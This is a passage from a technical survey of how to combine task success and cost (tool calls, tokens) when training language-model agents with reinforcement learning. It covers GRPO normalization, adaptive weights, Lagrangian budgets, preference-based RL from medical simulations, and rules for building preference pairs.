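where α sets the strength of the pressure. With α = 1, the four runs earn 0.68, 0.35, 0 and 0. A response with little task reward gains little by being short, so it can't make up for poor work by saving tokens. An added length penalty, by contrast, lowered the task reward at every λ they tried. After 800 training steps, GR3 scored 44.0% on AIME24 with 8,760 tokens per response, against 41.0% and 12,885 for GRPO without length control. They choose α so that the length factor doesn't reverse the advantage of typical high-quality runs. But GR3 still normalizes within the group, so a group of A and B gives ±1 at any α.

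### Normalizing separately, or not dividing at all

GDPO does keep the weight in groups where every run succeeds. If w is the weight on cost and the weight on success is 1, a run's advantage is

normalized success − w × normalized cost.

When every run succeeds, normalized success is zero, so A and B get advantages of +w and −w. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, but this doesn't cancel w as long as the batch also contains other kinds of groups.

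However, w is no longer the penalty per call. Dividing each measure by its own standard deviation makes the effective λ equal to w times the standard deviation of success divided by that of cost. This is about 0.175w for the four runs and 0.143w for a group of only B and C. The same w therefore gives different penalties per call on different tasks, depending on how much the sampled runs vary. A developer who knows what a call costs can no longer set w directly from that figure. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, calling GDPO a form of implicit reward weighting.

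The evidence for GDPO is mixed. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared it with GRPO on tool calling, training Qwen2.5-1.5B five times with each method. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% and 76.3%, respectively. Two groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and got opposite results. Liu, Dong and colleagues report higher accuracy for GDPO on all five benchmarks, but Wei and colleagues measured an average of 45.5% for GDPO and 48.1% for GRPO. At 7 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods.

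A more direct fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. At λ = 0.05, A and B then get advantages of +0.15 and −0.15, which shrink in proportion to λ. The penalty per call also stays the same on every task. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* uses undivided advantages for all its methods, partly because the division distorts results in ways that depend on group size.

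In the tool-calling experiment, though, this change reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs to 0%, and average accuracy was 29.3%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to instability. The reward scales may also have contributed, because correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so without the division, format would have had little effect on most updates. The failure is therefore weak evidence against undivided advantages when the developer has chosen the scales carefully.

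*APR* (2026) describes the same cancellation of the length penalty and switches to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out groups in which all runs have the same result. Success varies within the remaining groups, so λ can no longer cancel in this way. But the model then learns nothing about saving tokens from problems it always solves, where saving them is probably safest.

### Weights that change during training

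A fixed weight may suit the start of training and not the end. Wei and colleagues therefore recalculate the weights as training proceeds. Their method, LEAD, normalizes success and length separately and gives each a weight in proportion to

relative variation × (remaining room for improvement)^α.

A reward's relative variation is its standard deviation divided by the absolute value of its mean, then divided by the sum of that ratio for both rewards. Its remaining room is the distance from its mean to its maximum, as a fraction of its range. LEAD smooths the weights over about 20 steps. It also sets a target length for each problem, equal to the mean length of the model's current correct answers, and lowers the length reward for answers that are shorter or longer than the target.

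On five mathematics benchmarks, LEAD raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 51.9% to 53.4% and cut its responses from 9,213 to 3,714 tokens. The weight on length started near 0.5 and fell to about 0.07. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.2%, although every other method in the comparison reduced it more.

Most of the improvement at 1.5 billion parameters doesn't seem to come from changing the weights. In a sweep of fixed weights, GRPO's best accuracy was 48.1%, while LEAD with a fixed 4:1 ratio of success to length reached 52.7%. Changing the weights added only 0.6 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 0.9 points that Wei and colleagues found when they ran the full method with three random seeds. The practical benefit of changing the weights is more that the developer doesn't have to run the sweep.

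Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a simpler rule. They multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the mean reward rescaled so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1, and γ controls how strongly the rule acts. If 95% of runs stay within the budget and 40% succeed, then γ = 1 multiplies the budget weight by 0.05 and the success weight by 0.6, which reduces the budget's weight relative to success to a twelfth of its original value.

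The new weights can reverse the sign of a run's advantage. A failed run with normalized scores of +1.2 for length and −0.8 for success has an advantage of +0.4 with equal weights but −0.42 with the new ones, before the final rescaling across the batch. In mathematics experiments with two or three rewards, the rule improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't guarantee that the model will keep meeting goals it has already met. If many tasks are beyond the model, success still appears to have room for improvement, so it keeps a high weight even when training can't raise it further.

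Another approach chooses weights separately for each group. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rewards Disagree* that separate normalization leaves conflicts between goals unresolved. Their method, GRAB, calculates the weights from the correlations between rewards within a group. A video model trained with GRAB produced 13% to 39% fewer tokens, with accuracy competitive with that of hand-tuned weights. They used four rewards, but the method offers little for success and cost alone, because the formula gives each a weight of one half whenever both vary, unless the two are perfectly correlated.

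All these rules change the objective during training, so even if the final policy is good, the developer can't tell directly how much success it gives up to save a call.

### A ceiling that protects successes

Hu and colleagues instead ask how large λ can be before a success gets a negative advantage. Their answer, with the length reward equal to minus the cost, is

λ = share of failures / (mean length reward − lowest length reward).

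Half of the four runs failed, and the mean length reward, −4.25, is 3.75 above the lowest, −8, so λ is 0.5/3.75, or 2/15. B's advantage is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The full method, SmartThinker, applies the length reward only to successful runs and counts only the tokens beyond an estimated best length for the problem.

The formula recalculates λ for every group, so there is no weight to tune. But if every run in a group succeeds, the share of failures is zero and so is λ. SmartThinker therefore applies no pressure to save tokens in these groups, while GRPO applies full pressure regardless of the value of λ.

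On three mathematics benchmarks, the method still cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 9,980 tokens to 5,169, while accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.9%. A version with a fixed coefficient reached 57.5% accuracy but used 3,644 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which is better at equal length. Responses to problems the model always solves probably became shorter because the model carried over habits it learned on other problems.

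### Setting a budget instead of a price

Developers often find it easier to name an average budget than a price. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximize the success rate subject to a limit B on mean length. Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price that training adjusts to meet the limit, and the reward for a run is

success − λ × max(cost/B − 1, 0).

After each batch, λ changes by η × (mean cost/B − 1), where η is a small step size and B is the budget. If the budget is 4.5 calls and the batch averages 6, λ rises by η/3. Costs within the budget carry no penalty, because a penalty that kept rewarding shorter responses drove the model towards extremely short ones.

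They also cap λ at B/(C_max − B), where C_max is the highest possible cost, so that no failure within the budget can outscore a success. With a budget of 4.5 calls and a maximum of 10, the cap is 0.82. They prove that, in an idealized version of the method, ignoring savings below the budget lowers the success rate by at most B/C_max. They call this bound conservative. In their experiments, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, the bound is about 0.5.

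The measured drop in accuracy was much smaller. Their first model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 51.1% to 50.3% accuracy, while its token count fell from 5,176 to 2,462. GRPO with the same maximum length in training but no length penalty gave 48.4% accuracy and 3,484 tokens.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) tested a similar method against the same reward with a fixed λ. The target applied to the average length in training, and the results come from four harder contest benchmarks.

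| Model and target | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

Adapting λ helped in the first two cases and made almost no difference in the third, where both versions lost more than 5 percentage points of accuracy. A fixed λ that is about right may do just as well. None of the models met its target on these benchmarks, so a budget that applies to the training problems doesn't necessarily hold on harder ones.

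The cap on λ can also prevent the method from meeting the budget. Take the earlier task on which the policy can produce only B, the 8-call success, and C, the 1-call failure. With a budget of 4.5 calls, B's reward is at least 0.36 for any λ up to the cap, and C's is 0. Training therefore favours B until the policy averages 8 calls. λ would have to rise to about 1.29, where the two rewards are equal, for training to reach the permitted half-and-half mix. In practice the budget covers many tasks, and calls saved on easy ones can offset successes that take many calls on hard ones. When they can't, a developer has to give up either the budget or the rule that a success always earns more than a failure.

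### Which objections remain

The repairs differ most in groups where every run has the same result. The table shows how strongly each repair pushes towards lower cost in those groups.

| Method | Every run succeeds | Every run fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum with GRPO | full strength at any λ | full strength at any λ |
| Payment for low cost only on success, with GRPO | full strength at any λ | none |
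| Weighted sum without division | in proportion to λ | in proportion to λ |
| GDPO | in proportion to w | in proportion to w |
| SmartThinker, or leaving such groups out | none | none |
| LACONIC | full strength if costs over the budget vary | full strength if costs over the budget vary |

Developers can combine the repairs. For example, rewarding low cost only on successful runs and skipping the division would preserve λ's effect when every run succeeds and remove the pressure to give up when every run fails. The cancellation comes from a particular way of calculating advantages, so developers can avoid it without giving up scalar rewards. They can also keep scalar rewards from scoring a low-cost failure above a high-cost success by using a conditioned bonus, GR3 or a low enough λ.

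A Lagrange multiplier changes the reward as the policy changes, so it also addresses much of the objection that no fixed reward can express a limit on average cost. Someone still has to choose the limit, just as the other repairs require someone to choose a number such as the reward for a long success, w or γ. SmartThinker makes this choice automatically, using a rule that perhaps no developer wanted.

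None of the repairs gives the success rate strict priority over mean cost. Bian and colleagues' results at 0.3 show how much accuracy a model can lose even when every success outranks every failure. Their results were better at 0.5. Combined with an advantage that divides by the number of successes in the group instead of the standard deviation, this value cut tokens by 65.5% while average accuracy rose slightly. The model still trades success against cost, though at a better rate.

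Liang and colleagues object more broadly that all methods of this kind merge the rewards into one signal before updating the model, so conflicting goals compete within the same update. They train a separate policy for each reward, plus one that captures failures of any kind, and combine them when the model generates text. The developer can then change the trade-off without retraining, but each token takes more computation to generate. On two sets of science questions, scored for accuracy and format, their method beat the best alternative by 17.8 points with one model but by only 0.6 with another. The objection also applies to preference pairs, because whoever marks one run as better has already merged success and cost into a single judgment.

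## The argument for comparing runs instead of scoring them

Any method that trains on a combined reward needs someone to first choose a number that trades one result against another. The argument against choosing this number comes from medicine. In 2009, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy for simulated patients and set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Two years later, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues called this number rather arbitrary in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* and proposed comparing treatments instead. In 2012, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues developed the idea into a general framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

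### The cancer simulation

Each simulated patient has a tumour size and a level of toxicity, which measures how ill the drug makes them. Once a month for six months, the policy chooses a dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. The highest dose reduces tumour size by 0.6 and raises toxicity by 0.6. A larger tumour also raises toxicity, and higher toxicity helps the tumour grow. The monthly risk of death depends on the sum of tumour size and toxicity, and is about 13% when the sum is 2 and about 63% when it is 4.

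*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) gives the reward in full. Each month, a living patient earns 5 points if toxicity rises by less than half a unit and loses 5 if it rises by more. The same rule applies to tumour size, and a patient with no tumour left earns another 15 points. A death subtracts 60 points.

With these numbers, a patient who dies can score higher than one who survives. A patient whose tumour disappears in the first month and who dies in the sixth scores 10 + 4 × 25 − 60 = 50. A patient who survives with a tumour, but whose toxicity jumps in two of the six months, scores 4 × 10 + 2 × 0 = 40. Any penalty for dying above 170 would prevent this, because no patient can score more than 110 before dying and no survivor can end below −60. So a scalar reward could have put survival first here, much as a small enough λ puts success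 first for an agent.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the number with a rule for comparing two treatments of the same patient:

- If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better.
- If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one is better only if it Pareto-dominates the other on highest toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise the rule does not rank them.

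### Learning from the comparisons

The method starts with a policy that picks doses at random. For a patient's current state and two of the four doses, it simulates ten pairs of runs. In each pair, one run starts with each dose, and the current policy chooses all later doses. If runs starting with one dose win significantly more often, the method records that dose as better in that state.

The method does this for many states and for all six pairs of doses. It then trains a classifier for each pair to predict the winner from tumour size and toxicity. The classifiers vote, and the new policy gives the dose with the most votes. The method then simulates new runs with this policy and repeats the process up to ten times. It needs a simulator that can restart a patient from the same state, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

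They trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 others against random dosing and the four constant doses. No random mixture of the constant doses could match the policy's averages for both toxicity and tumour size. Fürnkranz and colleagues also found that the policy had a significantly lower death rate than the alternatives. But neither paper tested a policy trained on the −60 reward, so the experiments couldn't show that comparisons worked better than that reward.

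### Against the scalar baseline

Busa-Fekete and colleagues ran that test in 2014, with mixed results. Their search generated candidate policies, kept the best and generated variations of those. One version ranked candidates by their average reward, including the −60, and the other by how often their runs beat those of other candidates. They also tested Cheng and colleagues' method and SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the scalar reward. They trained each method on 10,000 simulated treatments and repeated the process 100 times.

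SARSA learned fastest and earned as much total reward as the other methods. The comparison-based methods had a higher survival rate, but only during the first 4,000 or so training treatments. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues changed the simulation so that more patients survived, the comparison-based methods had the highest survival rates, although they earned no more reward than random or constant dosing. This is good evidence that the 2009 reward was a poor guide to survival, but a different scalar reward might have done better.

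Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried several. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

| Method | Survival rate | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-set rewards from the 2009 study | 18.8% | 2.28 |
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
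| Best weighted sum from a grid search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Scalar reward learned from pairs | 31.5% | 0.46 |

Cheng and colleagues' method beat the 2009 rewards by 3 percentage points, but a reward of +1 or −1 beat those rewards by 8. The best method used preference pairs to fit a scalar reward for each month of treatment, then trained on that reward with policy gradients.

In the version shown, the pairs recorded only which patient survived, the same information as the +1 and −1 reward. The extra 4.5 points therefore can't come from avoiding an exchange rate between survival and side effects. One likely reason is that the learned reward gives feedback every month instead of only at the end. The method also trains two policies at once, but this probably explains less. When Xu and colleagues trained two policies on the +1 and −1 reward and kept the better one, it reached only 27.4%.

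They also simulated sepsis patients, aiming to maximize survival with few blood-purification operations. This is closer to an agent's trade-off between success and tool calls. Compared with hand-set rewards, the two versions of their method slightly raised survival and used 7% and 15% fewer operations. A weighted sum used the fewest operations, but more patients died.

### Naming no exchange rate

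Of the four runs, A succeeds with 2 calls, B succeeds with 8, C fails after 1 and D fails after 6. In three of their six pairs, the successful run used more calls than the failed one. Whoever ranks those pairs has to weigh success against cost, even if they never put a number on the trade-off.

Their choices can reveal the number, though. If a developer's judgments follow a weighted sum, preferring B to C means λ is below 1/7. If the developer also prefers C to a success with 10 calls, λ is above 1/9. Choosing between two concrete runs may well be easier than naming a λ between 0.111 and 0.143.

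But a developer can also use such choices to set a scalar reward. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) uses patients' answers to questions to estimate how much they care about a drug's efficacy relative to its toxicity. The estimates serve as weights in a linear sum, weights that can change from one stage of treatment to the next. The difficulty of naming an exchange rate is therefore a reason to ask people for comparisons, but not necessarily to train the policy on them directly.

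The rule for cancer patients also implies an exchange rate, since it treats any amount of toxicity as acceptable in return for survival. Many patients might disagree.

### Keeping only the order

A pair records only which run is better, so any change to the reward that keeps the runs in the same order leaves the pairs unchanged. GRPO already has part of this advantage because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't affect it either.

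Pairs help more when a few runs have extreme costs. Suppose there were no limit on calls and D failed after 600 calls instead of 6. At λ = 0.05, its reward would be −30, and the GRPO advantages of A, B and C would be +0.61, +0.59 and +0.54. Training would reinforce C, a failure, almost as strongly as A. The order of the four runs would be the same, so the pairs wouldn't change. A developer could get similar protection with a scalar reward by capping the cost or taking its logarithm.

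Discarding the sizes of the differences creates a problem when the developer compares policies, because a policy produces different runs with different probabilities. Suppose one policy always produces B, while a second produces A 60% of the time and C otherwise. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call a policy better if its run is more likely to win the comparison. By that definition the second policy is better, because 60% of the time it produces A, which beats B. But the second policy fails on 40% of its runs, while the first never fails. With λ = 0.05, the expected reward is 0.60 for the first policy and 0.52 for the second.

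Fürnkranz and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which one policy is better than another only if, for every run, it is at least as likely to produce a run that good or better. The mixture is more likely to do at least as well as A, but the policy that always produces B is more likely to do at least as well as B, so the definition doesn't rank the two policies. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how much better A is than B, and B than C.

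### Leaving two runs unranked

A developer may not know whether B, an 8-call success, is better than C, a 1-call failure. A weighted sum ranks one above the other unless λ is exactly 1/7, where they tie. At that value, B would score higher if it used one call fewer. But a developer who can't decide between B and C probably can't decide between a 7-call success and C either. Preference pairs can represent this uncertainty because the developer can leave both comparisons out.

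However, unranked pairs provide no training signal. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that if a share p of patients die, at least p² of the pairs are incomparable under the cancer rule, which is at least 64% when 80% die. An agent that fails 80% of the time on a hard task would lose the same share of pairs, unless the developer also ranks failures by cost.

Leaving out unranked pairs can also do harm. When Xu and colleagues counted only survival, they could rank about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. A reward model trained only on these pairs gave one of two fatal treatments a 75% chance of being preferred to the other, although nothing in the data supported this. The resulting policy had an unsatisfactory survival rate. When they added the unranked pairs, labelled 50% for each side, survival rose above 30%. This label treats an unranked pair as a tie, which a scalar reward can also express. A tie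 is reasonable for two deaths when only survival counts, but not for B and C if the developer doesn't know which is better.

### What people find easier

Cheng and colleagues say that comparisons are often more natural and easier to obtain than numerical rewards. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on people, and a program made all the comparisons in their experiments.

They did show that comparing two actions takes less data than proving that one action is the best. They used two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, with between 3 and 17 possible actions. An older method learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than every other, and it succeeded less often as the number of actions grew. The method that used every significant comparison stayed about as successful. However, both methods got their training data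 from numerical rewards. The benefit came from using more of the simulated data, so it is little evidence of what people can judge.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention chess, where commentators mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, usually without saying how much a move changes the chance of winning. But each symbol grades a single move, so the example supports using rough grades as much as comparing pairs.

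Comparisons that are easy to make can still be wrong. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) call it unrealistic to simulate people as giving perfect preferences, so their benchmark tests learning algorithms on simulated teachers that are irrational in various ways.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The strongest theoretical argument for pairs is that they can represent preferences that no scalar reward can. Suppose three runs all succeed and, between any two, a developer prefers the one that is lower on at least two of three costs.

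| Run | Tool calls | Thousands of tokens | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| V | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| W | 6 | 3 | 6 |

U beats V on calls and tokens, V beats W on calls and minutes, and W beats U on tokens and minutes. No scalar reward can represent these nontransitive preferences, because it would have to give U more than V, V more than W and W more than U.

Such cycles are harder to produce with only success and one cost, because a run that is better on both measures dominates and there is no majority to count. Disagreement between people doesn't necessarily produce a cycle either. Suppose an odd number of developers each use a weighted sum with their own λ. For any two runs, developers with λ below some threshold prefer one and developers with λ above it prefer the other. The majority therefore always agrees with the developer whose λ is the median, and the group behaves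 as if it had that single λ.

Policies can form a cycle even when the ranking of runs is perfectly consistent. Take three policies that always succeed and choose each of three call counts equally often:

- P makes 2, 4 or 9 calls.
- Q makes 1, 6 or 8 calls.
- R makes 3, 5 or 7 calls.

If fewer calls are better, Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R, each in 5 of the 9 possible comparisons. All three average 5 calls, so a weighted sum gives them equal scores. The cycle comes from judging policies by how often they win. Busa-Fekete and colleagues handle such cycles by counting how many other candidates each policy beats, but here each beats exactly one, so they are still tied.

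### Markov decision contests

In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) define what the best policy is when preferences may be nontransitive. They replace the reward with a preference margin M(z, z′), which measures how strongly step z is preferred to step z′. A step is a state together with the action the agent takes in it. Swapping the two steps reverses the sign, so M(z′, z) = −M(z, z′). They call an environment with such a margin a Markov decision contest.

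Two policies can be compared by the average margin between random steps drawn from the long-run behaviour of each. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero. Any ordinary reward fits this definition when the margin is the difference between the two steps' rewards, and the optimal policies are then the usual ones.

The definition also works for cycles. If U, V and W are single steps and each win counts as a margin of 1, always choosing U loses to always choosing W, and every other fixed choice also loses to another one. Choosing each a third of the time gives an average margin of zero against any opponent, so this mixture is optimal. With a scalar reward, by contrast, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomize.

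Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if every fixed way of choosing actions eventually settles into one recurring set of states, then an optimal policy exists that depends only on the current state. They also prove that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of states times the number of actions. This is surprising because the standard approach treats each deterministic policy as a separate move in a game, and with 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million. Their linear program instead describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the same problem needs only 51 variables and 91 constraints.

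For larger problems, they propose an approximate algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, and test it on 13 simulated robot tasks. For 11 tasks, they derived the margins from ordinary rewards. The algorithm learned significantly more efficiently than SPPO, an earlier method for learning from preferences, on 6 of the 11 and less efficiently on 1. It also did better than SPPO on both tasks with nontransitive preferences. In one, a walking robot's high posture beats speed, speed beats stability, and stability beats a high posture, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each.

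These experiments show that the algorithm can find such a mixture, but not that anyone would want a robot to walk that way. They also compare the robot's behaviour step by step, while an agent's success is usually known only at the end. Colaço Carr and colleagues attribute part of SPPO's weaker performance to getting its preference signal at the end of an episode. In most of their environments, averaging the signal over more steps made learning worse.

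Contests also don't solve the earlier problem of an average budget of 4.5 calls. If B and C are the only possible runs, the optimal policy always produces whichever one wins under the margin, rather than the equal mix that the budget requires.

### Inferring what comes first

Cycles can also arise when people ignore small differences, as in the earlier example where a gain of up to one percentage point in success rate didn't count. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, account for ignored differences in a model called LORI, which uses a set of pairs to infer several reward functions, their order of priority and how large a difference must be to matter.

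For each reward function r, the probability that run x is significantly better than run y is

1 / (1 + exp(−α × (r(x) − r(y) − ε))).

The threshold ε is the difference at which this probability reaches one half, and α controls how consistent the judgments are. If neither run is significantly better on the most important reward, they are compared on the next most important one. LORI fits the reward functions and thresholds together by maximizing the probability of the observed preferences. With one reward function and ε = 0, it becomes the usual model in which only the difference between two scores matters.

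In a worked example, Hüyük and colleagues set α and ε to 1 and compare three options whose two rewards are (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2). Neighbouring options differ by only 0.6 on the more important reward, so about 43% of the time neither counts as significantly better on it. The other reward then strongly favours the earlier option, which is enough for each option to tend to beat the next. But the last differs from the first by 1.2, which is above the threshold, so it tends to win that comparison. If a coin toss settles the remaining ties, the three probabilities are 53%, 53% and 56%. (The paper gives all three as above 50% without mentioning ties, but two of them are then only 48%.)

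In another cancer simulation, the doctor's first priority is to keep the white blood cell count high enough, and the second is to shrink the tumour. From 1,000 pairs, LORI learned to predict new preferences with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a method that infers a single reward. A policy trained on LORI's rewards won 69% of comparisons with one trained on the single reward, though the margin of error was 15 points. The simulated preferences followed exactly the kind of rule LORI assumes. LORI's lead was smaller when they came from a single reward instead.

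Hüyük and colleagues applied both methods to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by real liver allocations in the United States in 2019. They estimated how urgently each patient needed a transplant and how many days of life it would add. The single-reward method produced a constant exchange rate, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit. In LORI's estimate, need comes first, and no benefit can make up for a difference in need of more than about 65 days. LORI's result fits the actual procedure, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and then lets doctors decline them.

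LORI could similarly reveal whether the people who judge an agent's runs put success first, and how much extra cost they ignore. If a developer has already written that rule into a program, LORI can only recover the same rule.

### When a program makes the pairs

That is the usual situation when success and cost are both measured. A checker determines whether the run succeeded, a counter records its cost, and a fixed rule picks the better run. Nobody has to judge individual pairs, so it doesn't matter whether people find comparisons easier than scores. Whoever writes the rule decides how to trade success against cost. If the rule ranks every pair without cycles, some scalar reward gives the same order. For example, a reward with a small enough λ gives the same order as the success-first rule.

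*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) scores each patient's treatment using clinical notes. It then pairs treatments whose scores differ by a minimum amount, preferring the one with the higher score, and fits a scalar reward to these pairs. The pairs help turn one score for a whole treatment into a reward for each step, but the method still needs a score. DPO also fits a scalar score to its pairs, although it never trains a separate reward model.

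Comparing runs still has some advantages. An extremely expensive run can't distort the comparisons among the others, and the developer doesn't have to choose a cap or a curve to prevent this. People can also compare runs on side effects that no program measures, such as how much an agent unnecessarily rewrote someone's files. And the developer can leave out pairs they are unsure about, training on A over B and C over D without ranking B against C. But the trained policy will still produce B and C with some probabilities, and without a comparison between them, those probabilities depend on the starting model and how it generalizes from the other pairs.

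## Building the pairs

A program that measures success and cost can build the pairs in six steps:

1. Sample several runs per task from the model that training will start from.
2. Record each run's success and cost.
3. Compare every two runs on the same task by a fixed rule, marking the better run as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Discard ties and near-ties.
5. Choose which of the remaining pairs to keep.
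6. Balance the different kinds of pair across the dataset.

Four runs give 6 possible pairs, eight give 28 and sixteen give 120. Sampling the runs therefore takes most of the compute, and there are often more pairs than training needs. What the model learns from the pairs depends on the last four steps.

### What different rules teach

Run A succeeded with 2 calls and run B with 8. Run C failed after 1 call and run D after 6. The table shows which pairs each rule produces. The last rule scores a run as success − 0.05 × calls and keeps a pair only if the scores differ by at least 0.5.

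| Pair | Success-first | Pareto dominance | Cheapest success against all others | Utility with a minimum gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A over C | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A over D | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B over C | yes | no | no | yes |
| B over D | yes | no | no | yes |
| C over D | yes | yes | no | no |

The success-first rule ranks all six pairs. In three of them (A over C, B over C and B over D), the chosen run made more calls, so these pairs teach the model that a success is worth the extra calls. A over B and C over D teach it to make fewer calls when the result is the same.

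Pareto dominance ranks only the pairs that nobody would dispute, and those pairs give no information about the trade-off. The chosen run made fewer calls in all three, so no pair shows a success chosen over a lower-cost failure. Ranking the runs by cost alone gives C, A, D, B, which agrees with every pair. A model could therefore fit the pairs perfectly by learning to make fewer calls and ignoring success. It could not fit pairs with equal costs and different results this way, but such pairs may be rare when costs vary widely.

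Pairing the lowest-cost success with every other run makes A the chosen run in three pairs. This rule never pairs two failures, but B, though successful, appears only as a rejected run, just like C and D. Training then discourages a success whenever the same task has another success at lower cost. The language model Kimi k1.5 was trained with a similar rule to shorten its answers.

The minimum gap can remove every pair of runs with the same result. Such runs differ in utility only by λ times the difference in their calls, so at λ = 0.05 a gap of 0.5 requires a difference of ten calls. The rule drops A over B and C over D, and the four remaining pairs don't train the model to use fewer calls when the result is the same. It seems simpler to set a separate minimum for each kind of pair, such as a difference of two calls for runs with the same result. A minimum gap is more useful where the ranking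 is doubtful. At λ = 0.2, C scores 0.4 more than B, and a minimum of 0.5 leaves that pair out.

### Pairs of two failures

Preferring C over D is easy to justify, because an agent that is going to fail should at least use fewer resources. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) found that tool-using agents were less efficient in failed runs than in successful ones, so there is waste to remove.

Preferring C to D is a problem because the model doesn't know in advance that it will fail. C differs from D mainly in stopping after one call, and stopping that early on another task could turn a success into a failure. Pairs of two failures are also most common when the agent fails often, which is where they do the most harm. If it fails on 80% of its runs, they outnumber the pairs of a success and a failure by two to one, so keeping every success-first pair mostly teaches the agent to fail in fewer calls.

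Pairs that compare two failed runs by cost make more sense when the developer knows the task is impossible, or when the cost is a harmful side effect that matters even in a failed run. Otherwise it is safer to compare costs only between successful runs.

*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, collects human judgments on pairs of successful runs of the same task. Annotators mark which run was more efficient or call it a tie, without seeing the counts of tool calls or turns of conversation with the user. Some pairs differ only in tool calls and some only in turns. In others, one run made more tool calls but took fewer turns, and these pairs show whether people mind extra tool calls or extra turns more. The benchmark converts all the choices into one penalty for tool calls and another for turns.

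### Balancing the kinds of pair

As a model improves, the mix of pairs changes even if no one intends it to. At a success rate of 90%, 81% of random pairs consist of two successes and only 18% of a success and a failure, so the model trains mostly on differences in cost.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a small experiment in which some pairs of responses were compared more often than others. The three responses had true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The dataset contained 50 comparisons between the middle and worst responses, but only 5 for each of the other two pairs. After DPO, the best response was the least probable, at 21%, while the worst had 32%. The average reward was lower than before training. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the average reward rose.

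This probably happened because the responses shared the policy's parameters, so fitting the most common comparison worsened the fit to the others. A language model's runs also share parameters, so too many C-over-D pairs might make A less likely, even though no pair ranks A below anything. A developer can prevent this by capping the number of pairs of each kind per task, or by giving the common kinds less weight in the loss. The mix of pairs also affects the trade-off the trained policy makes.

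### Best against worst

Developers of chat models commonly keep one pair per prompt, made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. *BEACON* (2025) describes a standard version that samples 16 responses per prompt and drops the prompt if all 16 get the same score.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this method on four models with 5 to 200 samples per prompt. Performance did not improve steadily with more samples and often declined. They then picked seven points in the distribution of scores for each prompt and tried all 21 ways of pairing them, training 84 models in total.

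Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean generally worked better than rejecting the worst one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pairing such a response with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. This was about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Small gaps did badly, and pairing responses one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%. The extreme pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues regard as a possible sign of overfitting. In practice, they recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five drawn at random.

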